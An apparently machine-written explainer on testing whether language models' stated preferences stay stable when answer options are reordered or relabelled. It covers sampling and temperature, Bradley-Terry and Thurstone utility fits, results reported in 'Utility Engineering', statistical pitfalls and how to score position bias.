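# Testing whether a language model's preferences survive reversed orderings and relabelled options

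## What it means for a language model to have a stable preference

Researchers study the preferences of language models mostly by making them choose. The prompt describes two outcomes, labelled A and B, and the model must answer with one letter. A preference is a disposition to rank one outcome above another, and a single answer is weak evidence of one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered OpenAI's GPT-4o $3,000 as option A and a car as option B, and it answered "A". When they swapped the options, it answered "A" again, this time choosing the car over the money.

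Mazeika and colleagues interpret the pair of answers as indifference, meaning that the model ranks neither outcome above the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which covers 30 models, instead argues that a model whose choice flips with the order or the labels is responding to surface form and expresses no preference at all. Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing how the model produces the answer letter and what would have to stay the same for that answer to count as a preference.

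### How a model is asked

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. When the answer is a single letter, the model may have given "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.3, but a tester who asks once sees only the letter that was drawn.

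A setting called temperature changes the probabilities from which the model's answer is drawn. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. A split of 0.7 to 0.3 becomes about 0.84 to 0.16 at T = 0.5 and about 0.60 to 0.40 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely letter approaches one. A tester who works at temperature zero and gets "A" ten times out of ten therefore cannot tell a split of 0.51 to 0.49 from one of 0.99 to 0.01. Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their questions ten times each at temperature 1. Ten draws are still few, since ten flips of a fair coin give a split of seven to three, or a more lopsided one, about a third of the time.

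Testers normally send each question as a stateless call, a query with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who query the company's Claude models, describes this default, under which a programmer who wants the model to take account of a conversation must send all of it again with each request. The model therefore has no record of its first "A" when it produces the second. This avoids a problem with surveys of people, who remember their answers and may try to look consistent. The problem returns if a tester puts both questions into one conversation. A tester can also write the model's earlier replies by hand to check whether an invented first answer influences the second.

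Newer models reason before they answer, and this has changed what a tester can measure. Testers used to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "The answer is (", and let the model add a single token. Anthropic's models after the 4.5 generation do not support this. In the multiple-choice example in Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 5.5 uses 32 output tokens to give a one-letter answer because it thinks first, and the programmer sees none of the thinking without requesting a summary. According to Anthropic's advice on migrating to newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 also allow only the default temperature. Opus 5 thinks by default, and a programmer can switch the thinking off only below the two highest effort settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, temperature and token probabilities are unavailable whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot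 run without it.

When a model reasons before it answers, a tester can only repeat the question and count the answers. The reasoning varies from call to call and affects the answer, so the share of "A" answers estimates the average probability of "A" over all the reasoning the model might write. The letter alone does not show whether the reasoning compared the two outcomes or started from whichever option came first and gave reasons for it.

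Models sometimes refuse or hedge instead of choosing an option. Anthropic's example code checks that the reply is one of the permitted letters. A tester should also report how many replies fail that check, because dropping them can bias the remaining sample.

### Rankings and utility functions

The vocabulary for preferences comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics. The notation x ≻ y means that x ranks above y, and x ~ y means indifference between them. Using these terms does not assume that a model feels or wants anything. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses "preferences" only in the sense that a model behaves *as if* certain orderings had generated its choices. Economics has a similar old dispute, and philosophers still discuss whether the economists' "preference" is the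 everyday mental notion or a separate theoretical concept (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, one ranks above the other or the two tie. They are transitive if x ≻ z whenever x ≻ y and y ≻ z. A utility function assigns each outcome x a number U(x), such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y.

Complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of outcomes always have a utility function. One such function, U(x), is the number of outcomes that rank below x. If x ≻ y, then y ranks below x and, by transitivity, so does everything below y, so U(x) exceeds U(y) by at least one.

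Transitivity must also hold for ties, a requirement that short definitions often omit. Suppose a model treats a car as tied with both $3,000 and $3,100, yet ranks $3,100 above $3,000. Its strict preferences don't form a cycle, but no utility function fits them and the ties together, because the ties would require all three options to have equal utility. Alternatively, the model may have no ranking between the car and either sum, in which case completeness fails instead. Mazeika and colleagues call a missing ranking a preferential gap. A forced choice cannot distinguish a gap from a tie, because the model must pick one of the listed answers in both cases.

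A gap in an agent's preferences need not be a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists ask only that the preferences be "coherently extendible", which means that one could fill the gaps without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. In everyday life, people often neither have nor need a complete ranking, according to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences. Someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which is best does not need to rank the other four.

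With infinitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee a utility function. The standard counterexample is a lexicographic ranking, in which any gain in one good outweighs any amount of another. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent such a ranking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. Each possible quantity of the first good would need its own interval on the number line, and the line cannot hold that many separate intervals. Tests of language models avoid this problem by using finite lists. *Utility Engineering* uses 500 outcomes, and the study by Chawla and colleagues uses 50 items per task. But a model that put one value absolutely first would still receive ordinary-looking scores on such a list, and an analyst would be wrong to infer a general rate of exchange from them, because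 the model would have none.

The numbers also represent only the order of the outcomes. Any transformation that keeps this order gives an equally good utility function, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 100 describe the same ranking. Choices between the outcomes themselves are not enough to show that the step from the second outcome to the third is larger than the step from the first to the second. For that, a researcher needs, for example, choices between lotteries or an assumption about the noise in the answers.

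### What should not change the answer

A model's answers can form a complete and transitive ranking even if they don't depend on the outcomes. For example, if a tester asks a program that always prints "A" to compare every pair of outcomes on a list, and always presents the alphabetically earlier outcome as option A, the answers rank the outcomes alphabetically. A utility function fits them without error. The tester discovers the problem only by swapping the options, because the program still prints "A" and so picks the other outcome.

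The program lacks invariance. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of experiments on human choice, the psychologist Paul Slovic divides this requirement into two parts. Description invariance means that a preference does not depend on how the options are described, and procedure invariance means that it does not depend on the method of asking. Slovic notes that if either fails, utility maximisation cannot represent the preferences.

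Slovic illustrates procedure invariance with weights. A person can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same order. Choosing between two outcomes is like using the balance, while giving each outcome a price or rating is like using the scale.

For a language model, description invariance means that its preferences stay the same when the options are reordered, relabelled or reworded. Order and labels contain no information about a car or a sum of money, so it is hard to defend a preference that depends on them. Rewording is harder to judge because a new phrase can add information, and a changed answer counts against the model only if the outcome described is still the same. Procedure invariance means that the model expresses the same preferences through choices, prices,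 ratings and free answers. It also requires consistent answers to opposite questions about the same decision, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?"

If a model has a stable preference, its probability of choosing each outcome should stay about the same when the options are reordered or relabelled. Individual replies can still differ because they are random draws. For example, if a model picks the car 60% of the time when the car is listed first, it should pick the car about 60% of the time when the car is listed second.

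People fail both tests. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that different descriptions of the same decision problem can produce different preferences. In the experiments that Slovic reviews, many participants chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. A model that fails such a test may therefore differ very little from people.

### Three explanations of a model's answers

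The simplest hypothesis is that the model has one stable ranking, and each answer reflects that ranking with some noise and some distortion from the format. Mazeika and colleagues defend a version of this view. They distinguish coherent values that shape decisions from the "parroting" of opinions, and they find that circular preferences become rarer as models grow, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest ones. If they are right, order and labels should matter mainly when the model values two options almost equally, averaging over formats should cancel their effect, and other ways of asking should produce the same ranking.

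The model may instead construct a preference when someone asks for it. Slovic argues that people do this for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. They have no "master list" to consult, so they start from a salient number and adjust it, or take the option that is better on the most important dimension. Their answer therefore depends on what the question makes prominent. Slovic cites Tversky and Richard Thaler's story of a baseball umpire who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". A model that constructed its preferences this way would shift its answers with the format in regular, repeatable directions, even on questions that are not close to a tie.

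However, not every shift of this kind means that a preference is being constructed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes three cases among human annotators, whose judgements developers use to train models, and the distinction also applies to the models themselves. An annotator who constructs a preference weighs legitimate considerations differently in different contexts. The data can look similar when an annotator has no underlying preference, or when the answers depend on wording and presentation order. A model's tendency to choose the option labelled "A" involves no weighing of considerations, so it is poor evidence that the model is constructing a preference.

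The remaining hypothesis is imitation, in which the model answers "A" because a helpful assistant character, or a person in its place, would probably give that answer. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to model the people and fictional characters who appear there. Further training then refines one character, the helpful Assistant, and the chatbot's reply is the model's continuation of the Assistant's turn in a written dialogue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this account in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. If the model is imitating a character, the preferences may belong to that persona and not to the model, as Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*.

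Imitated answers can be orderly. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and at 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. The same model can therefore produce very different rankings when told to. If a model is imitating a character, its answers should stay stable while the character stays the same and change when the prompt introduces a different one. The imitation hypothesis can overlap with the other two, because an imitated character might have a fixed ranking, or might resemble people closely enough to construct preferences as they do.

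### Why stability matters

Much of the interest in stable preferences comes from value audits, which question a model to find out what it values. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade the lives of roughly ten Christians for the life of one atheist. This result is much less alarming if it reflects the layout of the questions rather than how the model ranks outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that when the deployment context changed, the overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by large factors. An audit could therefore rank outcomes correctly but misjudge how much the model values one relative to another.

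Even a stable preference may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models made coherent choices but did no better work when promised an outcome they ranked highly than when promised a low-ranked one or nothing.

Models also serve as judges that compare two texts and name the better one. The judge's preference is then the output people use, so a bias towards the first position rewards whichever text comes first. Chawla and colleagues cite a finding by Xu and colleagues that circular judgements make the final ranking depend on the baseline against which the judge compares the candidates. They add that a user receives only one sampled answer, so a judge whose ranking looks stable on average may still treat two users differently.

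Stable preferences matter for AI welfare because, if a model can fare well or badly at all, one possible measure of its welfare is how far it gets what it prefers. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual environment and their choice of conversation topics. They found reliable correlations, stronger in some models than in others. But responses also changed when they perturbed the prompts, and they remain uncertain whether they measured welfare. Preference satisfaction is of little use as a measure if a preference lasts only for one call, and if the preference belongs to an imitated character, it is unclear whose welfare satisfying it would serve.

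## Collecting choices and fitting a utility scale

A stability test compares at least two measurements of the same preferences, so the tester first needs a standard way to measure them. The usual method is pairwise elicitation. The tester asks the language model to choose one outcome from each of many pairs, counts how often it picks each outcome, and fits a set of utilities to the counts. Mazeika and colleagues used this method in *Utility Engineering*, and later studies have adopted their procedure.

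### From outcomes to counts

The tester begins by writing the outcomes as short sentences. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and include hours of work, new jobs and government policies. Each sentence describes a change without stating the starting point. For example, a language model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to a cure. Two models that value the same things can therefore get different scores if they assume different starting points.

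The next step is to choose which pairs to ask about. A list of n outcomes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so asking about every pair is manageable for short lists. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked about all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 calls. But 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million calls per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of these pairs, or 7%, which took 179,300 calls.

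They chose these pairs adaptively. They started with random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and fitted a provisional scale. They then added pairs in batches of up to 500, refitting after each batch. They favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar provisional utilities and had so far appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are more informative than distant ones, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, where almost any scale would predict the model's choice.

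However the tester chooses the pairs, the comparisons must connect every outcome to every other, either directly or through a chain. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a necessary condition for a global ranking. If a tester compares gifts only with gifts and policies only with policies, the data don't determine how gifts rank relative to policies.

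The tester then fixes a template, the text that surrounds the two outcomes. *Utility Engineering* uses the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and requires a one-letter answer. For each pair of outcomes, it collects ten answers in each order and pools them. If the model picks x in 15 of the 20 answers, its estimated probability of choosing x over y is 0.75.

Finally, the tester fits a utility scale to most of the pairs and checks whether it predicts the choices in the rest. Each outcome in the remaining pairs must also appear in the pairs used for fitting, because otherwise it has no score.

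### Two models of a noisy choice

An ordinary utility function ranks two outcomes but cannot explain why the higher one wins only 15 times out of 20. A random utility model explains this by adding random noise to both utilities at every comparison and choosing the outcome with the larger total. The noise often reverses the order of two outcomes whose utilities are close together and rarely does so when they are far apart. Under this assumption about noise, the share of wins can be used to estimate the distance between the utilities as well as their order.

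The simplest version is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each outcome x a utility u(x) and sets

P(x ≻ y) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))).

The probability that the model chooses x over y depends only on the gap u(x) − u(y), which equals the logarithm of the odds of that choice. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change these probabilities, so a tester has to fix the zero point by convention, for example by setting one outcome's utility to zero.

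Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It draws the utility of each outcome from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with its own mean μ and variance σ², and sets

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), a study of listening tests, presents the two formulas as the logistic and probit cases of one family. When every outcome has the same variance, they give almost the same predictions.

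Letting the variances differ makes the Thurstone model more flexible. Under Bradley–Terry, if x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least 90% of the time. Fang and colleagues call this property strong stochastic transitivity. The property can fail when variances differ, because a very high variance for z moves all its comparisons towards 50%. Neither model allows a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each more than half the time, because each utility (or mean) in the loop would have to be higher than the next.

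A good fit is significant because random answers would not fit well under this restriction. For 500 outcomes, the probabilities for all the pairs could in principle be 124,750 unrelated numbers. Bradley–Terry replaces them with 499 parameters, and the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* uses 1,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a language model chooses $10,000 over a car in 15 of 20 calls and the car over a kayak in 16 of 20. The odds are 3 to 1 for the money over the car and 4 to 1 for the car over the kayak. In the Bradley–Terry model, the differences in utility are the natural logarithms of these odds, 1.10 and 1.39. If the kayak's utility is set to zero, the car has a utility of 1.39 and the money 2.48.

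These scores also predict how the model will choose between the money and the kayak, a pair the tester has not yet asked about. Multiplying the odds from the first two comparisons gives 12 to 1 in favour of the money, so the model should choose it 92% of the time, or in about 18 calls out of 20. A Thurstone model with equal variances predicts 93.5% from the same data. If the car's variance is three times that of the other two outcomes, the prediction rises to about 98%, because the car then accounts for more of the noise in the first two comparisons and is absent from the third. Two pairs are too few to determine the variances, so the Thurstone model needs more data.

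If the model then picks the money over the kayak in 18 of 20 calls, one scale explains all three results. If it instead picks the money in only 8, it prefers the money to the car, the car to the kayak and the kayak to the money. Fitting software will still return a scale. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the utilities that make the observed counts most probable, and here it gives 0 for the kayak, 0.34 for the car and 0.47 for the money.

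| Pair | Observed share | Share predicted by the fitted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Money over car | 75% | 53% |
| Car over kayak | 80% | 58% |
| Money over kayak | 40% | 62% |

The tester can see the problem only by comparing the predictions with the counts, because nothing about the three utilities themselves looks wrong. The scale predicts the wrong preference for one pair and badly understates the strength of the preference in the other two. A published list of utilities is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of fit.

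If the model chooses the money in all 20 calls against every other option, the money's maximum-likelihood utility is infinite, because a larger gap between it and the other options always makes the data more probable. Fitting software avoids this by limiting or penalising extreme values, so the size of the gap at the top of the scale depends partly on the software's settings.

### Coherence in 23 models

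Mazeika and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Their main measure, utility model accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs for which the fitted scale and the majority of the model's answers favour the same outcome. GPT-4o reached 92.0%. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge used here as the measure of model scale. More capable models also split their answers less evenly between the two outcomes in a pair, and their preferences contained fewer cycles.

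The paper appeared in February 2025, and a revised version with the same main results appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The revision drops the word "genuine" from the February version's conclusion that models have "genuine internal utilities". It also adds a section on limitations, states that held-out pairs are always random, and compares GPT-4o with a program that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip.

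The coin-flipping program has an accuracy of 50.3%, so the fitting method does not produce coherence from random answers. Its average confidence, the mean share of answers going to the more popular outcome in each pair, is 58.7%, even though its true probability is always 50%, because the sample is small. Twenty fair coin flips rarely split ten to ten, and the larger side gets 58.8% of them on average. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% is far above this level, but 60% would not be evidence of even a weak preference.

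The figures for cycles are harder to interpret. The text of both versions puts the probability of a cycle in a random triple of outcomes below 1% for the largest models, but the conference version lists GPT-4o's log probability of cycles as −1.61. If the logarithm is to base 10, as in the paper's graph, this is about 2.5%. The coin-flipping program's −0.484 would then be 33%, but three independent coin flips form a cycle only 25% of the time, so the measure may not count cycles in the ordinary way. However the figures are interpreted, GPT-4o has far fewer cycles than chance would produce, but the probability is not below 1% for every large model in the study.

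The choice of outcomes also affects these results. When a list contains both asteroid impacts and kayaks, many random pairs are easy, and a language model can order them correctly while being erratic about close ones. The training pairs in *Utility Engineering* are mostly close and the test pairs are random, so the test is probably easier than the training data. The accuracy measure also considers only which outcome wins each pair, so a scale that predicts 55% for an outcome the model chose 95% of the time is still counted as correct. A tester who cares about the sizes of the gaps should also compare predicted and observed probabilities, and report accuracy separately for close pairs.

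Mazeika and colleagues tested the gaps between scores by asking models to compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If the scale measures utility in the sense of expected utility theory, a lottery's score should equal the average of its prizes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The error in this prediction fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. This is better evidence for meaningful gaps than accuracy on pairs, since a scale could put every outcome in the right order and still fail the lottery test.

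The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models show the same coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted Thurstone scales to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four domains. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% over the 28 fits and never fell below 88.9%. Even Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, averaged 93.6%. However, three of the domains described numbers of lives saved, so simply picking the larger number would probably decide many of those pairs. Average accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for policy proposals, which don't allow that shortcut.

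### Repetitions, ties and refusals

With 20 calls, the standard error of an estimated probability near 50% is about 11 percentage points. If a pair splits 12 to 8, the true probability could easily be 50% or 75%. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that 20 answers measure each pair only coarsely, but report that more answers barely changed the fitted utilities. This is plausible because each outcome appears in about 36 pairs, and errors in the individual pairs partly cancel. A tester who wants to know whether a single preference survives a change of format cannot rely on this cancellation and needs many more calls for that pair.

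For general claims about a set of questions, adding questions usually helps more than repeating the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. Asking each question K times divides only the second part by K. In Miller's example, the probability of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, going from 10 repeats to 20 reduces the variance by only 8%, whereas doubling the number of questions halves it.

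Reading the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B" directly removes the randomness from sampling, but only works for models that answer without reasoning first. Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute. In the same example, temperature zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The problem is worse for preferences, because the gaps between options on a utility scale come from how the model's answers split, and temperature zero erases that split.

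Occasional random answers can distort the gaps too. If a language model answers one call in ten more or less at random, a Bradley–Terry fit will place the outcomes too close together. Chawla and colleagues, who argue that several rankings predict choices better than one, add a term for these random answers. The choice is a fair coin flip with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If α is 0.2, the most one-sided split possible is 90 to 10.

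The tester must also decide whether the model may decline to choose. Under a forced choice, random answers, the same letter every time, and a preference that reverses with the order of the options can all produce a pooled split of ten to ten. Mazeika and colleagues treat constant letters as indifference, but that interpretation needs its own test. Allowing "no preference" as an answer separates declared ties from these patterns, and Fang and colleagues list extensions of Bradley–Terry that handle ties, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson. However, a model may use the extra option to avoid sensitive comparisons.

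Refusals have a similar effect, even when the template forbids them. If a model refuses 12 of 20 calls and picks x in 7 of the other 8, the measured preference for x is 88% but rests on only eight answers. Refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the list. A model might answer every question about kayaks and refuse half the questions about human lives, which would make the scale least reliable where readers care most. Counting refusals for each pair, as well as in total, shows where this happens, and refitting without the worst pairs can show how much they affect the scale.

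### Counting items instead of calls

Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about a model's preferences in general, so a study with 179,300 calls may provide less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model prefers outcomes that help other people to outcomes that help itself. The tester writes 50 pairs, asks about each one 20 times, and finds that the model chooses the outcome that helps others in 60% of the 1,000 calls. Treating the calls as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 63%, which would make the preference look certain.

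Now suppose the model is nearly unanimous within most pairs, so that the shares for the 50 pairs have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then 40/√50, or 5.7 points, and the interval runs from 49% to 71%. Because the interval includes 50%, a different set of 50 pairs might have shown no preference.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, uses this formula to argue that researchers should analyse items instead of pooled calls. In the example, ρ is about 0.65, so the design effect is about 13, and the 1,000 calls carry as much information as 75 independent ones. Miller found the same problem in ordinary benchmarks whose questions come in related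 groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Pairwise comparisons are also dependent because pairs share outcomes. If the description of the car is oddly attractive, it affects every pair that contains the car. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that the usual way of fitting Bradley–Terry assumes that all comparisons are independent. Standard theory also assumes that the choice of pairs is unrelated to the utilities, but an adaptive procedure chooses pairs by their estimated utilities. A practical remedy is to leave out a tenth of the outcomes at a time, together with all their pairs, and refit the scale. If a conclusion changes noticeably between refits, it depends on a few outcomes.

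For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one observation. *Utility Engineering* reports a correlation between coherence and MMLU scores across 23 models, and all the open ones on the paper's list belong to four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. Models from one family share methods and often training data, so the 23 observations are not independent. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 independent groups for the usual error formulas and warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. The correlation is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

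### Why one template is not enough

Held-out pairs test whether a fitted scale predicts choices between new combinations of outcomes. Because they use the same template and descriptions as the training pairs, they cannot show whether the scale still predicts choices when the question is asked differently.

If a program always picks the option with the longer description, and no two descriptions have the same length, a scale can fit its choices perfectly, as with the program that always prints "A". But swapping or renaming the options does not expose the problem here, because the program still picks the longer description. If the tester rewrites "You receive a car" as "You receive a car with four wheels and an engine", the car moves up the scale, a sensitivity to wording that the fit to the original choices did not reveal.

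The same argument applies to a language model that has a real but different ranking under each template. Scales fitted under two templates could each reach 95% accuracy on their own held-out pairs and still disagree about which outcomes were best. Mazeika and colleagues therefore refitted their scales under other languages, phrasings and labels, and reported high correlations, though only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. By contrast, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay for a flight or an apartment, and found that no single utility function could reproduce them.

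To compare two templates, a tester should give the model the same pairs of options under both and analyse the difference for each pair. Miller recommends this paired design for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to templates. If scores under the two conditions correlate at 0.5, the paired design halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with using separate sets of questions of the same size.

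The tester also needs to run the original template twice. With 20 calls per run, two runs of an identical question near 50% will typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance. A 15-point shift on one pair after a wording change is therefore no evidence that the wording mattered.

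## Swapping the order of the options

The smallest change a tester can make to a template is to list the same two outcomes in the opposite order. The car and the $3,000 stay the same, so if the model's choice changes by more than chance would explain, the order caused the change. Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, which cancels much of the effect of order but also hides how large it was.

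### Scoring a swap

A swap yields two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that the model chooses x when x comes first, and p₂ the probability that it chooses x when x comes second. Then

preference for x = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

position bias = p₁ − p₂

A positive difference means a pull towards the first option, and a negative one means a pull towards the second.

| x comes first | x comes second | Preference for x | Position bias | Pattern |
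|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | Prefers x in both orders |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | Random answers, or a tie |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | +100 points | Always takes the first option |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | −100 points | Always takes the second option |
| 95% | 55% | 75% | +40 points | Prefers x, with a pull towards the first option |
| 55% | 15% | 35% | +40 points | Prefers y, with the same pull |

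Three of these patterns have the same average of 50%, so a tester needs to report both numbers. The difference is also noisy. With 20 calls in each order, its standard error is 16 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 takes about 200 calls in each order.

Studies with many pairs often report order stability instead, which is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the same outcome in both orders. If a model has no position bias and chooses x with probability p, two single calls agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than 50%. A stability of 60% could therefore come from noise alone, but a stability well below 50% requires position bias.

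A model can change its answers when the options are swapped and still show little average bias towards either position, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study of political-science comparisons, repeated 493 identical requests to a model called JEV and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner more often, in 8.8% of pairs in one set of questions and 8.5% in another. The average bias was 0.036 towards the second option in the first set but only 0.003 in the other. The bias seems to depend on the question, so a tester cannot measure it once and subtract the same amount from every result.

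A large difference also doesn't prove that position is the cause. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), models judged pairs of sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype. Three Qwen models reversed their preferences almost completely when the sentences changed places. In the logs, one of them answered "Yes" to nearly every item and another answered "No", so the swap only changed which sentence their fixed answer counted towards. By contrast, gpt-oss-20B favoured the stereotype 82.6% of the time when it came first and 80.7% when it came second, which is a real preference by this test. Similarly, the usual template always labels the first option "A", so a model that always answers "A" may be following the position or the letter, and only new labels can separate the two.

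### Probabilities or log odds

The plain average assumes that position moves the probability by the same amount in both directions. The alternative is to assume that it moves the log odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures differences in utility:

log odds of p₁ = u + b

log odds of p₂ = u − b

Here u is the difference in utility between x and y, and b is the bias towards the first option. Half the sum of the two log odds gives u, and half their difference gives b. A small change in probability when the options are swapped can mean either a weak position bias or a strong preference, because a strong preference puts the probability near 0 or 1, where the same bias changes it less.

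The two methods can give very different results. An outside tester who reran some of the experiments in *Utility Engineering* asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving one person from a terminal illness, as option A, and receiving $30, as option B. The model chose the $30 with a probability of 68%. When the tester swapped the options, it chose to save the person with a probability of 99.999%.

For the life, p₁ is 32% and p₂ is almost 100%. The average is 66%, a mild preference for saving the life, and the position bias is −68 points. On the log-odds scale, u is about 5.4, which corresponds to choosing the life 99.5% of the time once the position bias is removed. To find out which scale is right, a tester would have to vary the sum of money and check whether the log odds in the two orders change by the same amount.

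The original study's first author could not reproduce this example. In his attempts, GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the outside tester repeated the same request, the probabilities jumped between two states, one about 60 to 40 in favour of the money and the other about 90 to 10 in favour of the life. The model tended to stay in one state for several calls in a row. If a tester runs all the calls in one order and then all those in the other, a jump like this will look like position bias. Alternating the two orders call by call and repeating the test on another day guards against this. The $30 result is weak evidence about how GPT-4o-mini values a life, or about its position bias.

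### Does "always A" mean indifference?

When GPT-4o chose between money and a car, it took the car in both orders at $1,000 and the money in both orders at $10,000. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders, picking whichever option had that label. The layout therefore did not determine every answer, and the model's choices shifted toward the money as the amount rose, as one would expect.

Mazeika and colleagues go further in Appendix G, arguing that models have learned to "always pick A" to express indifference when the template doesn't let them state it. On pairs where models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B". Their main evidence is that, across a wide range of models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders. Averaging turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which they interpret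 as indifference.

But averaging would also improve the fit if position overrode weak preferences. Take three gifts with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and a bias of b = 3 towards the first option. When two gifts differ by 1, the model chooses the better one 98% of the time if it comes first and 12% if it comes second, an average of 55%. When they differ by 2, it does so 99% and 27% of the time, an average of 63%. In a single order, the answers mostly reflect which gift came first. A scale fitted to the averages ranks all three gifts correctly, so averaging helps here even though the model is not indifferent between any of them.

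The improvement in fit therefore shows that the model has preferences as well as a position bias, but it doesn't show that the bias expresses indifference. Averaging also shrinks the measured gaps between options. In the example, a Bradley–Terry scale fitted to the averaged shares would put the gaps at about 0.20 and 0.54 instead of 1 and 2. If the tester took only the more likely letter each time, as at temperature zero, both averages would be exactly 50% and would no longer reflect the preferences.

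When the orders are balanced, the effect of position is roughly one more source of variance, which a Thurstone model already allows for, since it helps x in half the calls and hurts it in the other half. The averaged scale therefore keeps the same ranking, but the sizes of its gaps are less reliable because they depend partly on how strongly position affects the choice in each pair.

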